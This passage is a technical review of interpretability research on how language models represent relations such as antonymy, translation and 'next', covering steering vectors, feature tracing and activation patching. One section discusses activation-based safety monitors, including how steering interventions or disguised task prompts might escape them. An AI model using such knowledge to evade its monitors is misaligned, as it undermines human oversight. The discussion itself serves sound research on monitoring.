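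For the same behaviour, the cosine similarities between vectors from different kinds of prompt ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. One reason for the low values is that when a prompt ends in its answer, the model has to predict what follows the answer instead of the answer itself. Despite these differences, no kind of prompt consistently produced better vectors. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one vector also tended to be easy to steer with the others, and for many pairs of prompt types the correlation across behaviours was above 0.8.

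The agreement was much weaker for individual questions. Some vectors that worked on the same behaviours tended to succeed on different questions, and some correlations were negative. Steering also moved the answer in the wrong direction on 29 to 43 per cent of questions, depending on the kind of prompt. The correlations across behaviours may be high mostly because some behaviours are easier to steer than others, which would make any two reasonably good vectors look alike.

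The same could happen with antonyms. Suppose two vectors each produce the right antonym for 70 per cent of words. If their successes are unrelated, both will be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent of words and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent, so their outcomes will match on only 58 per cent. If the vectors have the same effect, their outcomes will match on nearly all words. Average accuracy can't distinguish these cases, so Nadaf's transfer results would be more informative if they included a word-by-word comparison.

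Braun suggests that the different vectors are linear approximations of one nonlinear representation. This would explain why they point in different directions and have uneven effects, but so would several partly separate representations of the behaviour.

### Replacing the added vector with a matrix

Adding a vector shifts every activation by the same amount. A matrix can change different activations in different ways, which might suit a relation like antonymy better. Razdan and Balamurugan (2026), in *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain*, include a comparison of the two methods on six tasks, among them antonyms, in three models. Their matrices are conceptors, which keep the directions along which a set of activations is strong and shrink the others:

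$$C = R\,(R + a^{-2} I)^{-1}$$

Here $R$ summarises how strong the activations are in each direction, and $a$ controls how much of the activations the matrix keeps. If a direction has strength $\lambda$ in $R$, the matrix multiplies the activation's component in that direction by $\lambda / (\lambda + a^{-2})$, a number between 0 and 1.

The conceptor matrices did at least as well as added vectors in 14 of the 18 comparisons. Like function vectors, they must rely on later layers to produce the opposite word. Swapping "big" and "small" with a matrix requires a reflection, which multiplies some direction by a negative number, and a conceptor has no negative multipliers.

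The comparison is also biased towards the matrices. Razdan and Balamurugan tried 24 combinations of $a$ and overall scale for the matrices at each layer, but only one strength for the vectors. They then reported the best results on the same 32 test prompts, so the matrices had more chances to score well by luck. The vector they added was an average of last-token activations, not a function vector built from causal heads.

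The scoring was also crude, because it checked only whether the next token began with the first three letters of the expected answer. A model that began "unkind" with the token "un" would score zero, while "confirm" would count as correct when the answer was "conceal". The researchers acknowledge the unequal search and describe the results as a record of an earlier experiment, not a fair benchmark. These results are too weak to show that antonymy needs a matrix.

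### Which kind of invariance each study measured

| Study | Direction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opiełka and colleagues, function vectors | Nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple choice | Often differs with the source format |
| Opiełka and colleagues, concept vectors | More alike across formats | More consistent, but weaker |
| Venkatesh and Kurapath | Cosines from −0.54 to 0.32 | Similar trait scores |
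| Nadaf | Cosine tested only as a predictor | Similar average accuracy on new templates |
| Davidson and colleagues | Mostly different heads; cosines only within shared heads | Both kinds of vector work, but less well on each other's test prompts |
| Braun | Cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 | Correlated across behaviours, mixed across questions |
| Razdan and Balamurugan | Not compared | Accuracy of vectors and matrices, with no test across formats |

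The multiple-choice function vector promoted an opening bracket where the English one promoted an antonym, so the two vectors must differ in directions that affect the model's output. A low cosine similarity alone wouldn't show this, because vectors can also differ in inert directions, which leave the output unchanged.

### Monitoring models through their activations

Several of these researchers draw conclusions for safety monitoring, in which developers would check a model's activations for signs of what it is doing. Nadaf warns that tools like the logit lens may miss an intervention that changes a model's behaviour, and recommends testing vectors by their effect on behaviour instead of by their cosine similarity or the words they decode to. *Steerable but Not Decodable* goes further in its conference abstract, calling such tools "blind" to these interventions in the most widely deployed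 model families.

That claim is too strong for the evidence. Only ten of the 72 cases were unreadable, and the evidence relies partly on unsteered activations. In Mistral Instruct, adding the antonym vector made the answer fully readable in at least one test. A monitor could also look for unusual activations without decoding any words. Shih and colleagues found steering vectors dozens of times longer than the natural differences between prompts, which might make them easy to detect.

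Davidson and colleagues argue that if a model represents a task differently when it comes from an instruction than when it comes from examples, a monitor built on one kind of prompt may miss the task in the other. They expect particular difficulty with prompts that mix instructions and examples or deliberately disguise the task. Venkatesh and Kurapath add that successful steering isn't enough to show that a vector represents a concept, so a vector that steers well may not be a good direction to monitor.

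Opiełka and colleagues consider concept vectors more reliable than function vectors for investigating what a model represents across formats, but none of these studies built a monitor from them. Two vectors can steer equally well without sharing a direction, whereas a monitor that reads one fixed direction needs the relevant activations to have a common component along it. Researchers could look for such a component by training a classifier on examples in one format and testing it on the other formats and on instructions.

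## Whether antonymy is shared across languages

A model that answers "dirty" after "clean →" and "sale" after the French "propre →" could be using the same representation of the word in both languages, the same representation of the relation, or both. Most researchers who study multilingual models ask about words, for example whether "clean" and "propre" produce the same internal state. A shared relation would be a signal for "give the opposite" that works the same way whatever the word's language.

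### How feature tracing works

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They studied features instead of attention heads. A feature is a pattern in the model's activity that often corresponds to something recognisable, such as a word, a topic or a step in a calculation. The model's own neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for its multilayer perceptrons with 30 million artificial neurons, only a few of which are active at a time. They treated each artificial neuron as a feature and labelled it by looking at texts that activate it.

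For a particular prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. This gives a network diagram called an attribution graph. They remove its weak connections and group features with related meanings by hand. The substitute model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so they add correction terms for the difference. They also copy the attention patterns (which tokens each head attends to) from the original model and hold them fixed. The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they test it by changing the features in that model and observing the output.

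"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that its method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

The antonym prompts were "The opposite of 'small' is", the French *Le contraire de "petit" est* and the Chinese equivalent, each followed by an opening quotation mark. The three graphs had much the same structure, in which features for smallness and oppositeness activated features for largeness. Separate features responded to the language of the text, including the language in which the quotation mark appeared, and determined whether the answer was in English, French or Chinese.

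The researchers classed 27 of the features as multilingual, and 20 of these were active in all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three graphs after pruning, so some features that were active in every language had little influence in at least one. The 27 exclude features already classed as language-specific, so 20 out of 27 is not the proportion of the whole circuit that the languages share.

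To check whether such sharing is widespread, Lindsey and colleagues recorded which features were active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation. They divided the number active in both texts by the number active in either, and compared this ratio with the ratio for unrelated paragraphs. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers, while features near the beginning and end of the model were mostly specific to one language. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a summary of the same research, the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

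In Haiku, the largeness features still have stronger direct connections to English words than to French or Chinese ones, as though English were the default output. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) tested whether shared features are really English features into which the model translates other languages. They trained models on different mixtures of languages and traced their features with the same method. Models trained without any English developed the same kind of shared representations, and language-specific processing again appeared in the later layers.

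### Swapping the antonym for a synonym

Lindsey and colleagues then replaced one part of the circuit at a time:

| Features replaced | Replacement | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym features at the last token | Synonym features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
| Size features at the word "small" | Temperature features from an English prompt about "hot" | An antonym of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
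| Language features at the last token | Those of another language | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The swap in the top row is the best evidence that the relation itself is shared across languages. The synonym features came from an English prompt but produced a French synonym in the French prompt, so they must specify the relation without specifying English. Similarly, Opiełka and colleagues found that concept vectors from English prompts made Spanish antonyms more likely.

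However, the swap worked only when the synonym features were much more active than normal. The researchers set them to six times their activity in the synonym prompt, though the answer began to change at about four times. That threshold was similar in all three languages, which suggests that the features have the same effect in each. But as with the tests of concept vectors at 10 times their normal size, this experiment doesn't establish what the features do at normal strength. The attribution graphs do use normal activity, but they describe the substitute model rather than the original.

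Every prompt contains a word for "opposite", so the oppositeness features might only represent the meaning of that word. The result would then be another example of a word meaning shared across languages. The antonym features at the last token seem to be more than this, because they become active just before the model gives the opposite of a recent adjective. A useful test would be whether they are also active after "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", where the model has to infer the relation from examples.

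The directions that activate the antonym and synonym features all have positive dot products with one another. The directions these features add to the residual stream have dot products that are none more than slightly negative, so the two kinds of feature are not geometric opposites. This is plausible, since the correct answer to both kinds of prompt is a word related in meaning to a given adjective, but it also means the swap exchanged two fairly similar signals.

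### How "small" becomes "large"

The original graphs couldn't explain the step from "small" to "large" because they held the attention patterns fixed. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) extended the method to cover attention patterns. How strongly a head attends to a token depends on a score, which is the dot product of a vector from the current position and a vector from the token. If each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, and researchers can see which pairs contribute most.

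In the French prompt, a limited set of attention heads mapped "small" to "large". Features for "opposite" at the last token and for adjectives at *petit* helped determine where these heads attended. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features in the attention calculation, the model began answering with *petit* or near-synonyms such as *faible* ("weak"). Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

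A forum post, *Antonym Heads Predict Semantic Opposites in Language Models*, had already described attention heads in models of various sizes and designs whose weights map "hot" to "cold" and "north" to "south". A head applies a linear map to the information it takes from a token, and a linear map can perform a reflection, which adding an offset can't do. If Haiku's heads work this way, the antonym signal only has to direct the right heads to the right word, and the heads do the reversing. The same signal can then serve for "small" and "large" and for English and French.

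### Patching word meanings between languages

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to ask whether models separate the meaning of a word from its language. They gave Llama 2 7B pairs of translation prompts, each with five examples. In one pair, the source prompt asks for "book" to go from German into Italian, and the target prompt asks for "lemon" to go from French into Chinese. They copied the residual stream at the last token of the source prompt into the target prompt, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts. The most likely answer depended on the layer:

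| Layer patched | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In the middle range, the copied state contains the output language but not yet the word. The model can therefore combine Italian from one prompt with "lemon" from the other. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues mention a study of factual recall in which information about the word appeared before the language.

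They next copied states from the German word for "book" to the French word for "lemon", at a chosen layer and all later ones. When they started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book". The state could represent a meaning independent of language, or it could represent a German word that the model then translates into Chinese.

To decide between these explanations, they averaged the states for the same word over prompts with five input languages. If the state for concept $C$ in language $i$ is a sum $z_C + z_i$, then the average is

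$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}(z_C + z_i) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_i$$

Averaging across languages leaves the concept part intact, but a mechanism for translating from German into Chinese should work less well on an average of German, Dutch, Chinese, Russian and Spanish states. Instead, the average made the right Chinese word more likely than a single language did. Averaging over different prompts for the same pair of languages did not help, so the improvement doesn't come only from removing noise. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, a model trained specifically to be multilingual. Llama 2 7B also wrote slightly better definitions from the averaged states than from those of a single language.

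The experiment shows that the states have a large part in common, but it does not rule out that they also contain language-specific information about the word. If each state had a common part and a smaller part specific to "book" in German or Dutch, averaging would strengthen the common part relative to the rest and could still help. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that concepts and languages might be entangled in subtler ways, and that they tested only simple concepts.

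Both prompts ask for a translation, so the relation never changes. A version for antonymy could copy the last token's state from a French antonym prompt into an English synonym prompt, at layers where that state already encodes the task but not yet the query word. If the model represents relation and language separately, some patch should make it give an English antonym of the English word. If it always represents them together, the antonym should be in French.

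### Heads that carry the word and heads that carry the task

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found that the word and the task depend on largely different attention heads. They started from how models copy text. A token induction head copies one token at a time, but the word "waxwing" might consist of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The researchers looked for heads that copy the whole word. They patched each head's output at the position just before "w" and measured whether this raised the probability of "ax", two tokens ahead. They call the heads with the largest effects concept induction heads. (These are not the concept heads of Opiełka and colleagues, who select heads by similarity.)

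They then gave four models a list of ten words, followed by the start of a list of the same words translated or otherwise transformed, which the models had to continue. Disabling concept induction heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms, but hardly affected the copying of meaningless tokens. Disabling token induction heads did the reverse in three of the models, and the results for the fourth, Pythia, were less clear. These results don't show that concept induction heads represent antonymy, because a model that can't retrieve the meaning of "clean" can't give its opposite, synonym or French translation, even if it has identified the task.

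Patching between translation prompts in Llama 2 7B separates the two roles more directly. When Feucht and colleagues copied the outputs of 80 concept induction heads from a Spanish–Italian prompt about "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt about another word, the model still answered in Chinese, but with the word for "child". Copying the outputs of function-vector heads from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one changed the output language instead, so the model translated the original German word into English rather than Russian.

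The two kinds of heads aren't completely separate. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept copying score also had by far the highest function-vector score, and the two scores had a weak positive correlation across all heads. In translation, the output language is part of the task, so the second experiment can't show whether function-vector heads would carry antonymy and French separately.

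A relation could also follow from the way a model arranges word meanings. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau used the weights of concept induction heads to extract the semantic part of Llama 2 7B's representations. Subtracting the vector for Greece from the vector for Athens and adding the result to another country's vector should then give that country's capital. This kind of arithmetic found the right word at most about 50 per cent of the time with the raw representations, but with the semantic part it was nearly as accurate as the model itself when given examples. They used the weights of token induction heads in the same way for spelling changes such as "code" to "coding", and accuracy rose from about 30 to 80 per cent.

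If "Greece" and *Grèce* have the same semantic part, a "capital of" offset should work in both languages, so the model doesn't need a separate representation of the relation for each. Antonymy can't be an offset, but a linear map on shared word meanings would also work across languages. The signal that starts the task could still differ between languages.

### Function vectors for translation

Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues studied that signal for translation in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026). They extracted function vectors from prompts that translate English words into French, German or Spanish, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters each. They then added each vector to prompts without examples and measured the rank of the correct translation among all possible next tokens. The test set had 120 English words and their translations into ten languages,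 including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi.

On average, the correct translation moved up the ranking in all ten languages, although each vector came from only one language. The gains were largest for languages whose words started far down the list. Laiyk and colleagues point out that a word can rise in rank without becoming the model's answer, since a word that moves from 10,000th to 5,000th place is still very unlikely. In their examples, the effect can also vary widely between languages. For "password" in Llama 3.2 3B, the Spanish *contraseña* gained 21 percentage points, while the listed words in Chinese, Japanese and Czech gained half a point or less.

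The attention heads used to build the translation vectors overlapped across directions much more than the heads for function vectors overlap with those for concept vectors. The three translation directions shared six of their ten highest-ranked heads in Tiny Aya, seven in the Llama model and eight in the Gemma model. Three random lists of ten heads would almost never have even one in common.

Laiyk and colleagues also removed the part of the residual stream that lay along each vector. Correct translations fell in the ranking, again in languages other than the one that supplied the vector, while accuracy on general benchmarks changed by at most three percentage points. Concept vectors lack this kind of test. Removing another task's vector for comparison would make the test stronger.

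They conclude that the vectors encode a largely language-independent translation signal. But every vector came from translation out of English, so the signal might instead be "say this in a language other than English". Opiełka and colleagues found a bias towards French in vectors from Spanish prompts, which is consistent with both explanations. Vectors for translation into English would help to distinguish between these explanations.

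This result can be reconciled with the patching by Feucht and colleagues, where function-vector heads determined the exact output language, if the heads carry both a general translation signal and a weaker signal for the target language. In a prompt that gives no target language, the general signal can promote words in many languages. In the patching experiment, Feucht and colleagues replaced the heads' whole output, including any information about Russian, with the output from a prompt whose target was English.

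### Whether shared causal features contradict the split between heads

Opiełka and colleagues concluded in 2026 that models represent relations abstractly, but that these representations differ from the ones that drive their answers. The antonym features in Haiku are a counterexample to the general form of this conclusion, because they are active in three languages and changing them changes the answer. They don't contradict the measurements behind the conclusion, which concern the heads with the highest causal and similarity scores.

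The unit of analysis accounts for much of the difference. A feature responds to one direction in the residual stream and can ignore everything perpendicular to it, whereas the cosine similarity of a head's outputs takes in everything the head adds. Suppose again that a head's output is $r + \varphi$, with a relation part $r$ of length 1 and perpendicular format parts of length 5. Its outputs in two formats have a cosine of only 0.04. But a feature that responds to the direction $r$ receives

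$$r \cdot (r + \varphi) = r \cdot r + r \cdot \varphi = 1 + 0 = 1$$

in both formats. Function-vector heads with very different outputs could therefore activate the same antonym features. Lindsey and colleagues themselves suggest that the antonym and synonym features can be understood as function vectors, which fits this explanation better than the idea that they come from concept heads. One could settle the matter in an open model by tracing which heads supply its antonym features.

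Changing a prompt's language has less effect than changing it to multiple choice. Even concept vectors were more similar across languages than between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. Function vectors also grouped antonyms across English and French, and patching single heads between languages made the right answer considerably more likely. On language, the evidence from heads and from features mostly agrees.

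The concept RSA score does not show this agreement because it is calculated over all three formats together. About 45 per cent of same-concept pairs in the 2026 study combine an open-ended prompt with a multiple-choice one. A head that grouped prompts perfectly by relation across languages, but treated open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same relation as unrelated, would therefore score only about 0.33 out of a possible 0.60. It could be causal and invariant across languages and still be left off the list of concept heads. Recalculating the scores from the open-ended prompts alone would show how much of the split between causal heads and concept heads depends on the multiple-choice format.

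The prompts are a more likely explanation than differences between the models. The prompts for Haiku name the relation, while those for Llama and Qwen give examples of it. Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does, but the top causal heads also differed from the concept heads in the two models with more than 70 billion parameters.

Kamath and colleagues also traced a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Haiku had features for "correct answer" at the option 1945, and heads at the end of the prompt attended to that option and retrieved its letter. When the researchers weakened these features on the right option and strengthened them on a wrong one, the model chose the wrong letter. If antonym questions work the same way, the model could use the relation at the options themselves, and the last token would mainly need a signal for finding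 the correct one. That signal could be the same for antonyms and plurals, which would help explain why their multiple-choice function vectors are almost identical. But some information about the relation must still reach the last token, because patching a single head's output from there into open-ended prompts helped the model give the right answer.

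## Why no invariant vector was found for previous and next

Antonymy, translation and category membership are all relations between word meanings. In 2025, Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads that consistently represent "previous" and "next", which can apply to anything in an order, but found none. They argued that language models lack a general concept of either relation, and that this is why models struggle to apply rules of order to unfamiliar material.

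### The list task and the marker task

The study presented each relation in three ways. The table uses the same marker sequences for both directions to show the difference.

| Presentation | Next | Previous |
|---|---|---|
| Item in a memorised list | Monday → Tuesday | Tuesday → Monday |
| Letter near a marker | . a c . \* b . d → b | . a c . \* b . d → c |
| Word near a marker | . big mask . \* control . house → control | . big mask . \* control . house → mask |

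The lists were the days of the week, the months, the alphabet, and numbers written as digits or words. The lists wrap around, so January follows December. Each marker sequence contains one star, three dots and four letters or words. The answer is the nearest letter or word on the correct side of the star, and any dots in between don't count.

With five solved examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 98 per cent of the list questions and 62 per cent of the marker questions.

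### How the heads grouped the prompts

No head in the model had a concept RSA score above 0.16 for previous and next, while the best score for the verbal relations was 0.75. The highest possible scores are similar in the two cases (about 0.87 and 0.82), so they don't explain the gap. A score of 0.16 means that two prompts with the same relation are more similar than two with different relations about 59 per cent of the time. The figure is 96 per cent for the best verbal head, and chance is 50 per cent.

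The concept vectors instead grouped list prompts by the list they drew on, such as weekdays or the alphabet, and marker prompts by whether they contained letters or words. But the researchers built these vectors from the three heads that best separated antonyms, categories and translations. There is no particular reason to expect those heads to represent order, so the search through every head is better evidence.

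The comparison with verbal relations is also uneven, because a head can separate verbal relations partly by the kind of word in the prompt, while previous and next prompts contain the same days, letters and stars and differ only in direction. The closest verbal equivalent would be separating antonyms from synonyms, but the 2025 study did not include synonyms. The verbal heads might have scored much lower on that test.

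### What a score of 0.16 rules out

With only two relations to tell apart, a head gets no credit for anything they have in common. A head that responded to order in general, and treated "previous" and "next" alike, would score about zero. To see what else the score could miss, we can calculate it for some idealised heads, assuming 50 prompts for each relation in each presentation:

| What the head's outputs encode | Score |
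|---|---|
| Direction, in the same way in all three presentations | 0.87 |
| Direction, in the same way for letter and word markers, and nothing about lists | 0.38 |
| Direction, in an unrelated way in each presentation | 0.28 |
| Direction, shared between letter and word markers, but with a stronger signal for the presentation | 0.22 |
| Direction, in an unrelated way in each presentation, with a stronger signal for the presentation | 0.09 |
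| Order, without direction | 0 |

The best real head scored below the clean versions of every head that shares direction between presentations. This makes a strong shared signal unlikely, even between letter and word markers, which use the same rule and layout. Noise would lower these scores, so a weak shared signal is still possible.

However, the model may not have been following the marker rule at all. Suppose that it found the star and then picked the nearest letter on either side at random. If the elements are in random order, one prompt in four has letters only on the correct side of the star, and there the model would always be right. In the rest it would be right half the time. Its accuracy would be

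$$\tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 62.5\%$$

Llama scored almost exactly this. The match could be a coincidence, since a model that sometimes follows the rule and sometimes makes other mistakes could get the same score. One could find out by checking how many of the wrong answers were the nearest letter on the other side. If most were, the model had not inferred the direction, and there was no representation of "previous" or "next" in the marker prompts for any method to find.

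### Two kinds of next

The invariance test is also valid only if "next" is the same relation in lists and near markers. This is harder to defend than the assumption that translating antonyms into French preserves the concept. The model learned in training that Tuesday follows Monday, which holds in every prompt, but it has to use word positions to find that "control" follows the star in one particular prompt. The two tasks also differ in whether the answer appears in the prompt. Even concept vectors for antonyms were less consistent between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, which differ in the same way.

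If these are two relations, it would be fairer to use only memorised lists and test whether "next" has the same representation for days, months and letters. Llama can clearly give the next item in these lists, and there is some evidence that other models share one representation of "next" across them. In GPT-J, the single "next item" vector that Todd and colleagues extracted worked for all three lists, although it may combine a separate part for each.

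Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, tested transfer between lists more directly in Qwen 2.5 7B. The prompts named the operation and applied it to the integers 0 to 15 or the letters a to p. The experiment had three steps:

1. Record the model's state at the end of a prompt asking for the number before 3, and again at the end of a prompt asking for the number after 3.
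2. Subtract the second state from the first.
3. Add the difference to the model's state when it is about to give the letter after "i".

Without the change, the right answer is "j". If the difference means "previous instead of next", it should push the model towards "h". The number 3 would correspond to "d" if both lists started from zero, so the difference can't produce "h" just by carrying over the answer to the original question.

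The difference pushed the model towards the right letter, with a larger effect than random vectors of the same length or a difference between the wrong pair of operations. Differences taken from letters also worked on numbers.

This was the only one of 36 combinations of wording, lists and operations that passed in both rounds of the experiment. Most of the others never reached the causal test, because the model first had to answer nearly all of the ordinary questions correctly. Only 12 combinations qualified in the first round and six in the second. Shan also calculated a separate difference for each number instead of averaging them into one vector, so the result is evidence that numbers and letters share part of the contrast between previous and next, but it doesn't show that one direction works for every item. The result is also consistent with the low RSA scores, because RSA compares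 the whole output of each head, whereas subtracting two states for the same number removes most of what they have in common, such as the list and the item.

### The letter-string test

To test whether the missing concept matters, Opiełka and colleagues used letter-string puzzles, which Douglas Hofstadter introduced to study human analogy-making. If "abc" changes to "abd", then "ghi" should change to "ghj", because the last letter is replaced by the next letter in the alphabet. In a harder version, the prompt gives an alphabet with some letters swapped, and "next" means next in that alphabet. If it begins "a u c d e", the letter after "a" is "u". Another version replaces the letters with an ordered list of symbols.

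The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B 20 prompts for each alphabet, with one solved example in each. They dropped "previous" because the model got almost none of those puzzles right. The results for "next" were:

| Letters out of place | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

Guessing would score 0.04 on letters and 0.10 on symbols. If each score comes from the 20 prompts, the model solved seven puzzles with the normal alphabet and three with symbols. The drop from seven to none is unlikely to be chance, but three correct with symbols is about what guessing would produce.

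They also compared the concept vectors for these puzzles with those for the list and marker tasks. If the model had one representation of ordered lists, the vectors for puzzles with only two letters out of place should be most like those for puzzles with the normal alphabet, and the similarity should fall as more letters move. Instead, each task formed its own cluster. Even the vectors for puzzles with the normal alphabet did not resemble those for list prompts such as "a → b". The researchers say this could be because the puzzles include a printed alphabet, or because the list task also covers days, months and numbers.

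They argue from these results that Llama answers list questions without a general concept of "next" and must instead use some strategy that works for familiar lists but fails on new ones. They think people probably apply a single function across all these domains.

The clusters are weak evidence for this because each puzzle has only one solved example, and with one example, concept vectors for verbal relations also grouped by surface form. Accuracy on abstract rules can also depend heavily on the number of examples. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports that Gemma 2 2B completed 17 per cent of ABA patterns after one example and 93 per cent after four. Mostly the same heads were involved throughout, but their effects grew with more examples, and there was similar growth on letter strings.

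Llama can almost always name the letter that follows another in the normal alphabet, yet it failed 65 per cent of the puzzles that use that alphabet. An unfamiliar letter order can't explain those failures. Llama may have failed to infer from a single example which letter to change, or the prompt format may have caused errors. Either problem could also explain some of the failures with scrambled alphabets.

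### Older models, adults and children

The prompts came from *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), which compared people with three OpenAI models that are now several generations old. On the simplest type of puzzle, averaged over all the alphabets, people scored higher (75 per cent) than GPT-3 (49 per cent), GPT-3.5 (35 per cent) and GPT-4 (45 per cent). People did about equally well with normal, scrambled and symbol alphabets, while the models did much worse on the unfamiliar ones.

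Lewis and Mitchell also asked the models directly for the letter before or after a given letter. The table shows accuracy for scrambled alphabets, counting only questions in which at least one of the two letters was out of its usual place:

| Model | Next letter (%) | Previous letter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 82 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 95 | 75 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 97 |

GPT-4 also made no mistakes with symbols, so it could find the next item in an order it had never seen. It still failed many of the puzzles, which doesn't fit well with the idea that models fail because they have no general concept of "next". However, the direct questions name the relation, while the puzzles require the model to infer it. A model might have a general concept that the word "next" activates but an example doesn't.

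Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that models can generalise to these alphabets. They blamed the earlier failures partly on poor counting, since one way to solve a puzzle is to convert each letter to its position in the alphabet. As Lewis and Mitchell describe the experiment, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did at least as well as people on "next" and "previous", but less well at sorting letters or correcting a wrong one. Lewis and Mitchell object that the puzzles don't require counting, because one can just find the neighbouring letter in the printed alphabet. That is true, but we still don't know which method the models were attempting when they failed.

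Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, gave similar puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024. Everyone started with the Latin alphabet, then moved on to the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols:

| Group | Latin (%) | Greek (%) | Symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
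| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models did about as well as the children or better in the Latin alphabet, but all of them did worse with symbols, while the children did not. The children weren't simply better at the puzzles, so this is the best behavioural evidence that people transferred the rules in a way these models did not.

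It is less clear that "next" and "previous" were the rules that failed to transfer. Claude 3.5 named neighbouring items about equally well in all three alphabets, even though its score on the puzzles fell. But when Stevenson and colleagues tested each rule in its own simple puzzle, the models repeated symbols easily but did poorly at moving back one or forward two.

"Previous" was hard for people too. The only puzzle that required it also involved doubling letters, and children solved it 38 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for Llama. Yet the children's overall scores held steady across alphabets. Llama 3.1 70B's near-zero score on "previous" puzzles therefore doesn't by itself show a failure of transfer, since it may reflect difficulty with the rule itself.

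### How 2026 models do

Newer models do much better. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models on six kinds of scrambled-alphabet puzzle, including "next" and "previous", with 100 examples of each. In a harder set, the strings used every second letter of the alphabet.

| Model | Neighbouring letters (%) | Every second letter (%) |
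|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM 5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

People in an earlier study scored 51.5 per cent on the harder set, and four of the five models scored higher. GPT-5.4 got at least 98 per cent on every kind of puzzle with neighbouring letters, including "previous". Correcting a wrong letter in a sequence was the most persistent difficulty. On the harder set, Kimi K3 succeeded at this 48 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for GLM 5.3 and 3 per cent for Qwen 3.8 27B.

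The older results therefore don't show a general limit of language models. Solving the puzzles clearly requires more than reciting the normal alphabet, but they all used the same scrambled alphabet, so they don't test whether the models can handle any order.

These scores don't show that the new models have an invariant vector for "next". A model that reasons at length before answering can work through the alphabet step by step, whereas Llama 3.1 had to answer immediately. But GPT-5.4 scored 89 per cent even at its lowest reasoning setting. Long and colleagues looked only at answers, not activations, so the models may have acquired a shared representation or may solve the task without one.

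### Whether a missing vector explains poor generalisation

The argument in the 2025 study is based on two observations about Llama 3.1 70B. The model has no head that represents "next" consistently, and it does badly on unfamiliar alphabets. Both could be true without one causing the other.

More recent work by the same group gives a reason to doubt that low accuracy on unfamiliar symbols means a model lacks an abstract representation. Pinier and colleagues asked models to complete patterns such as AAABAAA. In open-ended prompts, the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 were right at least 90 per cent of the time with English words but at most 33 per cent of the time with symbols, which resembles the same failure to generalise. In the related model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, however, accuracy on multiple-choice questions with symbols rose from 33.5 to 80.5 per cent when the researchers put the prompt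 into the chat format the model was trained on. The patterns and the model's weights were unchanged, so the model already had much of the ability.

A direct test would be to measure concept RSA scores for "next" in a model that can solve scrambled alphabets without writing out its reasoning. If no head in that model had a high score either, the lack of an invariant vector could not explain why other models fail at the task. If a head did have a high score, researchers could disable it and check whether accuracy fell more on scrambled alphabets than on the normal one. Only this second experiment could show that the representation helps the model generalise.

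The search could also have missed the concept. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only for linear representations, and that the model might encode previous and next nonlinearly. For example, if a model places the days of the week on a circle, each step to the next day points in a different direction. But such a model could still use one constant signal for "give the next item", so the circular layout doesn't fully explain the result. Researchers could look for that signal with a more sensitive method by training a classifier to tell "previous" from "next" on prompts about days, then testing it on months, letters and finally markers. Where the classifier stopped working would show how far the representation extends.

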